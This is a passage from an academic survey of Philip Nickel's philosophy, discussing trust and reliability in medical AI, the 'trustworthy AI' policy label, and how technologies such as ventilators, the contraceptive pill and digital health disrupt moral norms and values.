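The study used simulations, and specialists might have done better than generalists on the hard cases. It did not test research or the management of care, so it does not refute Nickel. But its results limit what the care manager can contribute. If a doctor and the system each have the accuracy found on the hard cases, and only one of them is right about a patient, it will be the system at least 79% of the time, however their errors overlap. A doctor who overrules the system on her own judgment alone will therefore usually make things worse. She needs a further reason, such as a symptom the patient never mentioned to the system.

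Buhr, Onder and colleagues (2025) nevertheless expect the doctor's role to become heavier. They deny that AI itself can be trustworthy, and ask whether a doctor or patient can check its reliability, using three of Durán and Jongsma's criteria: whether the results can be verified, how robust the system is, and what its record looks like. Where neither can check, there is what they call a reliability gap. They apply the test to three constructed cases:

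- A system that marks suspicious areas of skin meets all three criteria. The doctor can see what it has marked, compare this with her own examination, and explain it to the patient, so using the system may even increase the patient's trust in her.
- A system that predicts how a patient's Alzheimer's disease will progress meets the first criterion only in part, because nobody can confirm the prediction until years later.
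- A psychotherapy chatbot fails the first two. The doctor can tell whether its answers are plausible, but not whether the therapy as a whole is working as it should.

The less a doctor can check, the more the patient has to take on trust from her. This supports Nickel's prediction that physicians will mediate trust in AI, but it also means that they would have to vouch for systems that they can't assess and that may diagnose better than they do. In *Trust Over Time*, Onder, Rudra and colleagues add that patients have traditionally come to trust a doctor through repeated contact and her exercise of judgment, a process that AI alters.

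The cases are thought experiments, so they cannot show how patients would react. But if the argument is right, Hatherley's displaced doctor may also be the overburdened doctor, because she no longer makes the diagnosis but is still responsible for it. The practitioners' obligations then matter more, because she must rely mostly on evidence from them and from independent testers.

### Should policy speak of trustworthy AI?

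The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI made "trustworthy AI" a central policy term with its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019). The guidelines define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and name four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. They apply the standard to developers, organisations and the wider setting as well as to the software. The Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act drew on the guidelines.

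Hatherley calls the phrase "trustworthy AI" a conceptual misunderstanding and would prefer "reliable AI". He notes that the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the expert group, has made a similar criticism. In *Before and beyond trust*, Kerasidou, Kerasidou and colleagues doubt the policy as well as the wording, arguing that trying to base the public's relationship with medical AI on trust is at best ineffective. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson thinks we should aim to hold developers so thoroughly accountable that we no longer need trust. Nickel replies that accountability can support trust instead of replacing it. For example, people may feel calm getting into a driverless car partly because they know its manufacturer will have to answer for a crash.

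The most serious charge, made by Ryan, is that the phrase "trustworthy AI" blurs responsibility. Everett and colleagues describe related worries, including "ethics-washing", in which companies and governments use the label to look responsible while avoiding firm commitments. They also cite an experiment in which people making decisions in a simulated drone strike felt less responsible when an AI assisted them. This is evidence about how AI assistance affects its users, but it does not show that the word "trustworthy" contributed to the effect or that developers escape blame as a result. Nickel suspects that responsibility becomes unclear mainly because so many people design, install and maintain these systems.

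On Nickel's account, calling a system trustworthy should make responsibility clearer, because it implies that particular people must ensure the system does what they have invited doctors to expect. His four questions suggest that a general label isn't enough. A doctor could not learn from a general certificate for a readmission tool whether it suits frail patients on her ward, or whether managers also use it to rank staff. But "AI practitioners" is a broad category, and Nickel does not divide the duties between the company that builds a tool and the hospital that installs it, so a regulator would have to.

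In 2025, Starke, Gille and colleagues published *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care*, an attempt to settle on common terms. Eighteen experts from fields including computer science, medicine, philosophy and social science took part, 16 of them based in Europe. They met for three days in Lausanne in September 2022 and agreed on a framework and five cases: diagnosis, clinical risk assessment, public health surveillance, assistive technology and the allocation of resources. Small groups then wrote up the cases, and the whole panel compared and revised the results. The framework covers the setting of an AI system, the people involved, the cultural and historical factors that influence their trust, what makes the system trustworthy, and the effects of trust. The panel found that some factors mattered in all five cases. It considered regulation and design critical, but expected communication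 and good experiences with AI to shape users' trust the most.

The panel's members agreed more on which questions to ask about trust than on what trust is. The organisers chose the members, who also wrote the paper, so the result is not a survey of the field. Ferrario and Jongsma took part, but Nickel did not.

One of the panel's examples still fits Nickel's account well. A diagnostic system sorts chest X-rays, writes the reports for those it classes as normal, and sends the rest to radiologists. In a Finnish test on about 10,000 X-rays, it flagged 99.8% of the abnormal images but cleared only 36.4% of the normal ones. The system has authority to decide that no radiologist needs to look at an image, and it uses that authority cautiously, sending most normal images to radiologists too. The hospital and the manufacturer have to decide whether this is the right limit, and a high overall accuracy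 would not settle the question.

Nickel's influence on this debate so far seems to be academic. Ferrario cites *Trust and Obligation-Ascription* as an example of accounts that build moral commitments into trust, but takes a different approach. Nickel's account of medical AI appeared three years after the European guidelines, so it cannot have influenced them. There is also no clear case of a regulator, hospital or professional body adopting the account or its four questions.

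In *The Prospect of Artificial Intelligence-Supported Ethics Review* (2024), Nickel suggested that AI could help research ethics committees with their workload, for example by highlighting the relevant parts of an application and pointing to precedents. He wants committees to help develop such tools now instead of adopting whatever is available later. Committee members who had helped build a tool would also be better placed than most doctors who use medical AI to know what their tool is for and why they should rely on it.

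## How technology unsettles moral norms and values in health care

On Nickel's account of trust, a patient who trusts a doctor has some idea of what the doctor ought to do. New technology can make this unclear. When doctors first used machines to keep permanently unconscious patients breathing, neither they nor the families knew whether switching the machine off was a duty, a permissible choice or a killing. Nickel has written about such situations since 2019, partly within ESDiT, a programme of seven universities.

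The ESDiT programme runs from January 2019 to December 2028, according to Eindhoven University of Technology's *Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies (ESDiT)*. Its researchers study how technologies such as AI, robotics and climate engineering challenge the concepts and values people use in moral thinking. The Dutch research council NWO funds the programme through its Gravitation scheme, which offers the council's largest competitive grants.

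### Not knowing what one ought to do

The bioethicist Robert Baker calls a technology morally disruptive if it undermines established moral norms or ethical codes. His main example is the mechanical ventilator. Physicians in New York swore to do everything in their power for the benefit of the sick, which they understood to mean preserving life. By the 1960s, ventilators could keep some people with severe brain injuries alive indefinitely, and physicians no longer knew what the oath required.

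In *Disruptive Innovation and Moral Uncertainty*, Nickel (2020) explains this kind of disruption as moral uncertainty, or not knowing what one's own or other people's obligations are. A family at the bedside feels unsure because it lacks sufficient reason to settle the question, so its uncertainty is more than a feeling of doubt. It also differs from a moral dilemma, in which someone may clearly see two conflicting duties.

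Nickel develops two views of what is bad about this. On the harm account, moral uncertainty always harms people, because those who don't know their obligations can't properly exercise moral agency. The family cannot tell what to expect of the doctors, whether to blame them, or whether to feel guilty afterwards. People's distress is a response to this harm, not the harm itself.

The qualified harm account makes exceptions for two kinds of uncertainty. The first is uncertainty that belongs to moral progress. Most people now accept that doctors may withdraw ventilation from someone who will never regain brain function, and may use the organs for transplants if the family agrees. These practices have saved many lives, so it seems odd to say that people were harmed when the old norms began to weaken. The second is uncertainty that expresses careful deliberation, as when a physician in 1975 thought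 hard about whether to permit withdrawal. Nickel limits this exception to people who were in some way prepared for the question. The parents of a teenager injured in a motorcycle accident might deliberate just as well as the physician, but they are still harmed because the decision was forced on them.

A new technology can develop in several ways, so at first there may be no fact about whether the disruption it causes is for the best. Nickel accepts the strange consequence that, under the qualified account's exception for progress, uncertainty often starts out harmful and stops being harmful once a good outcome is settled, even if the people at the bedside notice no difference.

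The harm account can avoid this, and the objection from progress is weaker than it looks, because the account holds only that uncertainty makes people worse off in one respect. An operation can be for the best even though the pain afterwards is bad for the patient. Similarly, the ventilator can have been a great benefit even though it left some families in doubt for years. Nickel does not choose between the accounts. He thinks they have similar practical implications, because even a mere risk of harm is a reason to reduce that risk, but he warns that people who are convinced a technology is for the best will tend to discount the disruption.

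Some philosophers would deny that the family is stuck. They propose principles for acting under moral uncertainty. According to one, if every option might be permissible and might be wrong, then every option is permissible, so the family could either continue ventilation or stop it. Nickel replies that philosophers have not agreed on any set of such principles, which makes the principles more uncertain than the moral question they are supposed to settle. A family that relied on one might also find that nobody around them accepted their reasoning.

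### The pregnancy test, the pill and brain death

Tsjalling Swierstra and colleagues had offered a different explanation of how technology changes morality. People mostly follow moral routines without thinking about them. A new technology disturbs a routine, heated debate follows, and new routines may eventually form. Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel (2022) argue in *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change* that this doesn't explain why some changes of routine are disruptive and others are not. They imagine a world in which the contraceptive pill arrives and, within a year, people who used to urge chastity simply celebrate reproductive autonomy, so the routine changes without disruption. A technology can also be disruptive before it changes any routine. For example, a chip for selecting the characteristics of one's children could unsettle people before anyone had used it.

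They fill the gap with the ideas of moral uncertainty and moral inquiry, a term they take from the philosopher John Dewey. Inquiry is a community's search for values and concepts that would resolve its uncertainty. It differs from mere controversy because the participants could still agree. They use historical cases to show who becomes uncertain, about what, and when.

The home pregnancy test, introduced in the late 1970s, let women find out whether they were pregnant without a doctor. Some medical professionals objected, and one wrote to the *American Journal of Public Health* in 1976 to ask for legislation limiting the kits. The profession was concerned with who had the authority to establish a pregnancy, while many women wondered how to use the test without being judged. They took it in private but had to buy it in public, and some travelled to another town to do so. Some of the evidence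 of moral uncertainty is weaker. One husband recalled sniffing the test his wife had handed him because he had no idea what it was, which shows that the object puzzled him but not that he was unsure of his obligations.

The evidence about the contraceptive pill, which American regulators approved in 1960, is more direct. Students and staff at a public university in California discussed whether the campus health service should provide the pill. Some physicians argued that prescribing it was not medical treatment because people took it for social reasons. Many Black women distrusted birth control programmes because of the legacy of white control over Black sexuality under slavery, but they also had to contend with Black nationalist leaders who favoured large families. Nickel and colleagues call this pattern "differential disruption", meaning that the same technology raises different moral questions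 for people in different positions.

In the brain-death case, the uncertainty extended to the concept of death itself. From the early 1950s, ventilators kept patients' hearts beating by pumping air into their lungs. Some of these patients showed no brain activity on an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical signals. Doctors at first had no way to classify them. The neurologist C. Miller Fisher said of the comatose patients he saw in 1955 that "we had no language to describe them". In 1957, anaesthesiologists asked Pope Pius XII how to treat such patients, and he replied that it was for doctors to define death. One American newspaper took his statement to mean that doctors had the right to do everything possible to keep a patient alive, while another took it to mean that they were permitted to withdraw artificial means.

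Transplantation made the definition of death more important. Surgeons first transplanted a kidney successfully in 1954 and a heart in 1967. They could take a heart only from someone who had died, so a ventilated patient could be a donor only if the patient counted as dead. Participants at a 1966 symposium failed to agree on whether to redefine death, and some warned against doing so just to make transplants easier.

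In 1968, a committee at Harvard Medical School brought these discussions together. Its chairman, Henry Beecher, was mainly concerned with how to treat patients in an apparently irreversible coma, while the neurologist Robert Schwab had long been interested in the physiological signs of death. The members debated whether to propose criteria for irreversible coma, criteria for brain death, or a new definition of death. Doctors soon accepted the committee's criteria, although critics thought the committee was too concerned with the supply of organs and that its view of death was philosophically shallow. The rule that donors must be dead had not changed, but it now allowed donation from patients whom doctors would previously have considered alive.

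More medical facts alone would not have ended the uncertainty, because doctors could know everything about a patient's heart and brain and still not know whether the patient was dead, and therefore what they owed the patient. ESDiT researchers use the term "conceptual disruption" for such a challenge to a concept's meaning. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the programme's book, Van de Poel, Hopster and colleagues (2023) distinguish conceptual gaps, where no existing concept fits, from conceptual overlaps, where conflicting concepts seem to apply to the same thing. The ventilated patient looks most like an overlap, because the heartbeat suggests that the patient is alive while the unresponsiveness suggests that the patient is dead.

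Three cases cannot establish that disruption always works this way. Nickel and colleagues chose them partly because sources were available, and earlier writers had described each one as a revolution. They admit that the cases cover a narrow range, and suggest that social media may disrupt morality by dividing people into groups that no longer inquire together. That suggestion is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that a moment of moral uncertainty occurs whenever moral routines are disrupted.

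### Is uncertainty the same as disruption?

Lane (2025), in *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Moral Progress, and Rule Following*, objects that this account mistakes healthy moral inquiry for disruption. Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel describe the inquiry that follows a new technology as conflicting, personal and hazardous, but Lane points out that scientists also make progress through heated competition between rival views, and that people with nothing at stake in a moral question may reason about it badly. He also objects that the account treats social disruption as many individuals being uncertain, which leaves out what is social about it. He holds that disruption occurs when a community loses the "deep agreement" in judgement that its members need to argue productively.

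The first complaint is a fair criticism of the 2022 paper, which at one point defines disruption as the attempt to close a gap in people's concepts. It is weaker against the 2020 paper, where the harm is not knowing one's obligations. A profession can spend 15 years in healthy debate about withdrawing ventilation while each family that has to decide in the meantime lacks an answer.

Lane's alternative does not fit the brain-death case easily. Doctors disagreed about what death was, but they kept exchanging arguments and evidence, and eventually produced criteria that most of their colleagues could use. Lane could reply that the doctors first had to rebuild a deeper agreement. To test this, historians would need evidence of that agreement other than the fact that the inquiry succeeded.

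### Values that change for some people and not others

In *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change*, Nickel (2025) builds a broader theory on the idea that technology affects people differently. He accepts that values sometimes change in the way described by what he calls the Simple Change Model, on which nearly everyone in a society gives up one set of values and adopts another. The usual story of the sexual revolution has this form, with sexual freedom replacing chastity and fidelity. But he rejects the model as a complete account and adds two other patterns.

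In emergent value change, a substantial group of people adopts values that belong to a new activity and do not replace any earlier ones. Nickel's example is Jones, a teenager in Sacramento in the 1990s who discovers the internet and comes to value open access and playful friendships with strangers. He gives up no earlier values, because he had none about life online. His new values may later conflict with those of other people or other parts of his life.

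In differential value change, the values of groups in the same society change in different ways. The sexual revolution is again the example. Black Americans had regained control over having children only after the end of slavery, and that control was insecure. For them, the pill arrived alongside forced sterilisation and a stigma on Black fertility, so the usual story of a move from chastity to freedom does not fully describe their experience. Nickel admits it is hard to name the values they moved from and to, so the example shows that this story leaves people out but offers less help in deciding what should replace it.

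Nickel also argues against explaining value change entirely by outside forces. The philosopher Nigel Pleasants grew up in Britain in the 1960s and 1970s and absorbed racist and homophobic attitudes, but cannot remember losing them. He concludes that social structure explains such changes better than personal experience does. Nickel answers that ordinary adjustments need not be memorable, and cites an anthropologist who found women in Jordan perplexed about the norms of courtship and marriage as their country modernised. Those observations show that people can notice a change in values while it is happening, but not that noticing it affects the result. Nickel grants that how much the explanation needs individual experience is an empirical question.

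Ibo van de Poel and Olya Kudina, Nickel's co-authors in 2022, give a pragmatist account that focuses on values themselves. Following Dewey, they distinguish valuing, an immediate reaction for or against something, from values, which are general tools for judging situations. Technology puts people in situations where their reactions clash with their existing values. They may then reinterpret a value for the case at hand, revise it more generally, or form a new one. For example, discomfort about old photographs staying online forever led people to demand a "right to be forgotten". Nickel uses the distinction to explain how the attitudes of a group like Jones's can later become a widely debated value.

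The two accounts mostly answer different questions. Van de Poel and Kudina ask what happens to a value, and Nickel asks whose values change and whether they replace older ones. They differ more over whether change requires uncertainty. Van de Poel and Kudina think a clash between reactions and existing values can be enough. By 2025 Nickel partly agrees, since Jones adopts new values without perplexity.

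### Health data and "empowerment"

Hospitals, companies and researchers collect and combine health data on a large scale, which Nickel uses as a present-day case of moral disruption. According to PhilPeople's summary, his 2019 chapter *The ethics of uncertainty for data subjects* argues that people are uncertain about what data is collected, how it is analysed and who controls it, and that this uncertainty undermines both their trust in the institutions that hold the data and their ability to know their own obligations.

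Suppose a hospital asks a patient to share her records for research. If the research will improve care for everyone, solidarity may require her to agree. But if the data will mainly benefit a company, or if the results will misclassify people from groups underrepresented in the data, she may be entitled to refuse. Nickel thinks people in her position often cannot tell which situation they are in. The hospital could reduce her uncertainty by saying who will use the records and for what. That would help her form reasonable expectations, which Nickel thinks trust requires, but it would not settle how much patients owe medical research.

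Baker thinks professions can prevent lasting disruption by setting norms early, and that the American Medical Association failed to do this for the ventilator. Nickel points out that many new technologies have no comparable profession to set norms for them. Health data seems to be an example, because software companies and insurers handle it along with doctors. He suggests stable but flexible policies instead, though this leaves open who should make them.

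Digital health also unsettles ideas about who is responsible for a person's health. Developers often say apps and wearable devices "empower" patients. Nickel, Loosman and colleagues (2023), in *Justice and Empowerment Through Digital Health*, argue that this language exaggerates how much control people have, invites others to blame them when they fall ill, and hides who benefits. They cite a monitoring system for people with cognitive impairment whose designers assumed every user had friends and relatives a call centre could phone, when some had hardly any. In Mississippi, a telehealth programme for diabetes improved access to care and patients' test results, but insurers and public programmes would not have paid for it outside a research project.

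Nickel and colleagues considered redefining empowerment so that a technology would be empowering only if it helped those with the least access to care and the least understanding of health information. They decided against this because the new definition would not settle how to judge a cheap app that helps the worst off a little and everyone else a lot. It would also leave out autonomy, and would imply that members of the Quantified Self movement, mostly well-resourced people who track their own bodies, are wrong to feel empowered. They prefer to keep the existing concept and interpret it in light of several values, including justice and autonomy.

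They also discuss an indirect way of empowering people who use no digital tools. A busy city practice could give apps to patients who can manage their own chronic conditions, then use the mornings this frees up for patients who are hard to reach. But the plan may backfire, because confident patients with more data about themselves may ask for more appointments. The evidence that digital health saves resources is also inconsistent.

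De Proost and Grey replied in 2024 that the paper should have adopted relational autonomy, the theory that social relationships and power shape people's capacity to make their own decisions, and the capability approach, which measures well-being by what people are actually able to do and be. In their answer, also from 2024 and summarised on PhilPeople, Nickel and his co-authors welcome both theories as possible ways to spell out empowerment but refuse to build either into its definition. They doubt that a digital health project could first reform the social structures that limit people's autonomy. They also point out that some versions of the capability approach include play and relations with other species among the capabilities that health affects, so almost any useful app might qualify as empowering. Finally, they want researchers who reject these theories to be able to use the concept.

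This openness has a drawback. The 2023 paper starts with the complaint that companies use "empowerment" as a buzzword for products that mainly help people who are already well off. On the paper's account, helping such people still counts as empowerment, although it matters less for justice. A company can therefore truthfully keep using the word for these products, and critics will have to object to whom the products serve rather than to the word.

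The exchange touches on what health includes, but Nickel does not define health, and PhilPeople lists no work of his devoted to the concepts of health or disease. His papers on moral change concern norms, values and related concepts in medicine, such as death and empowerment.
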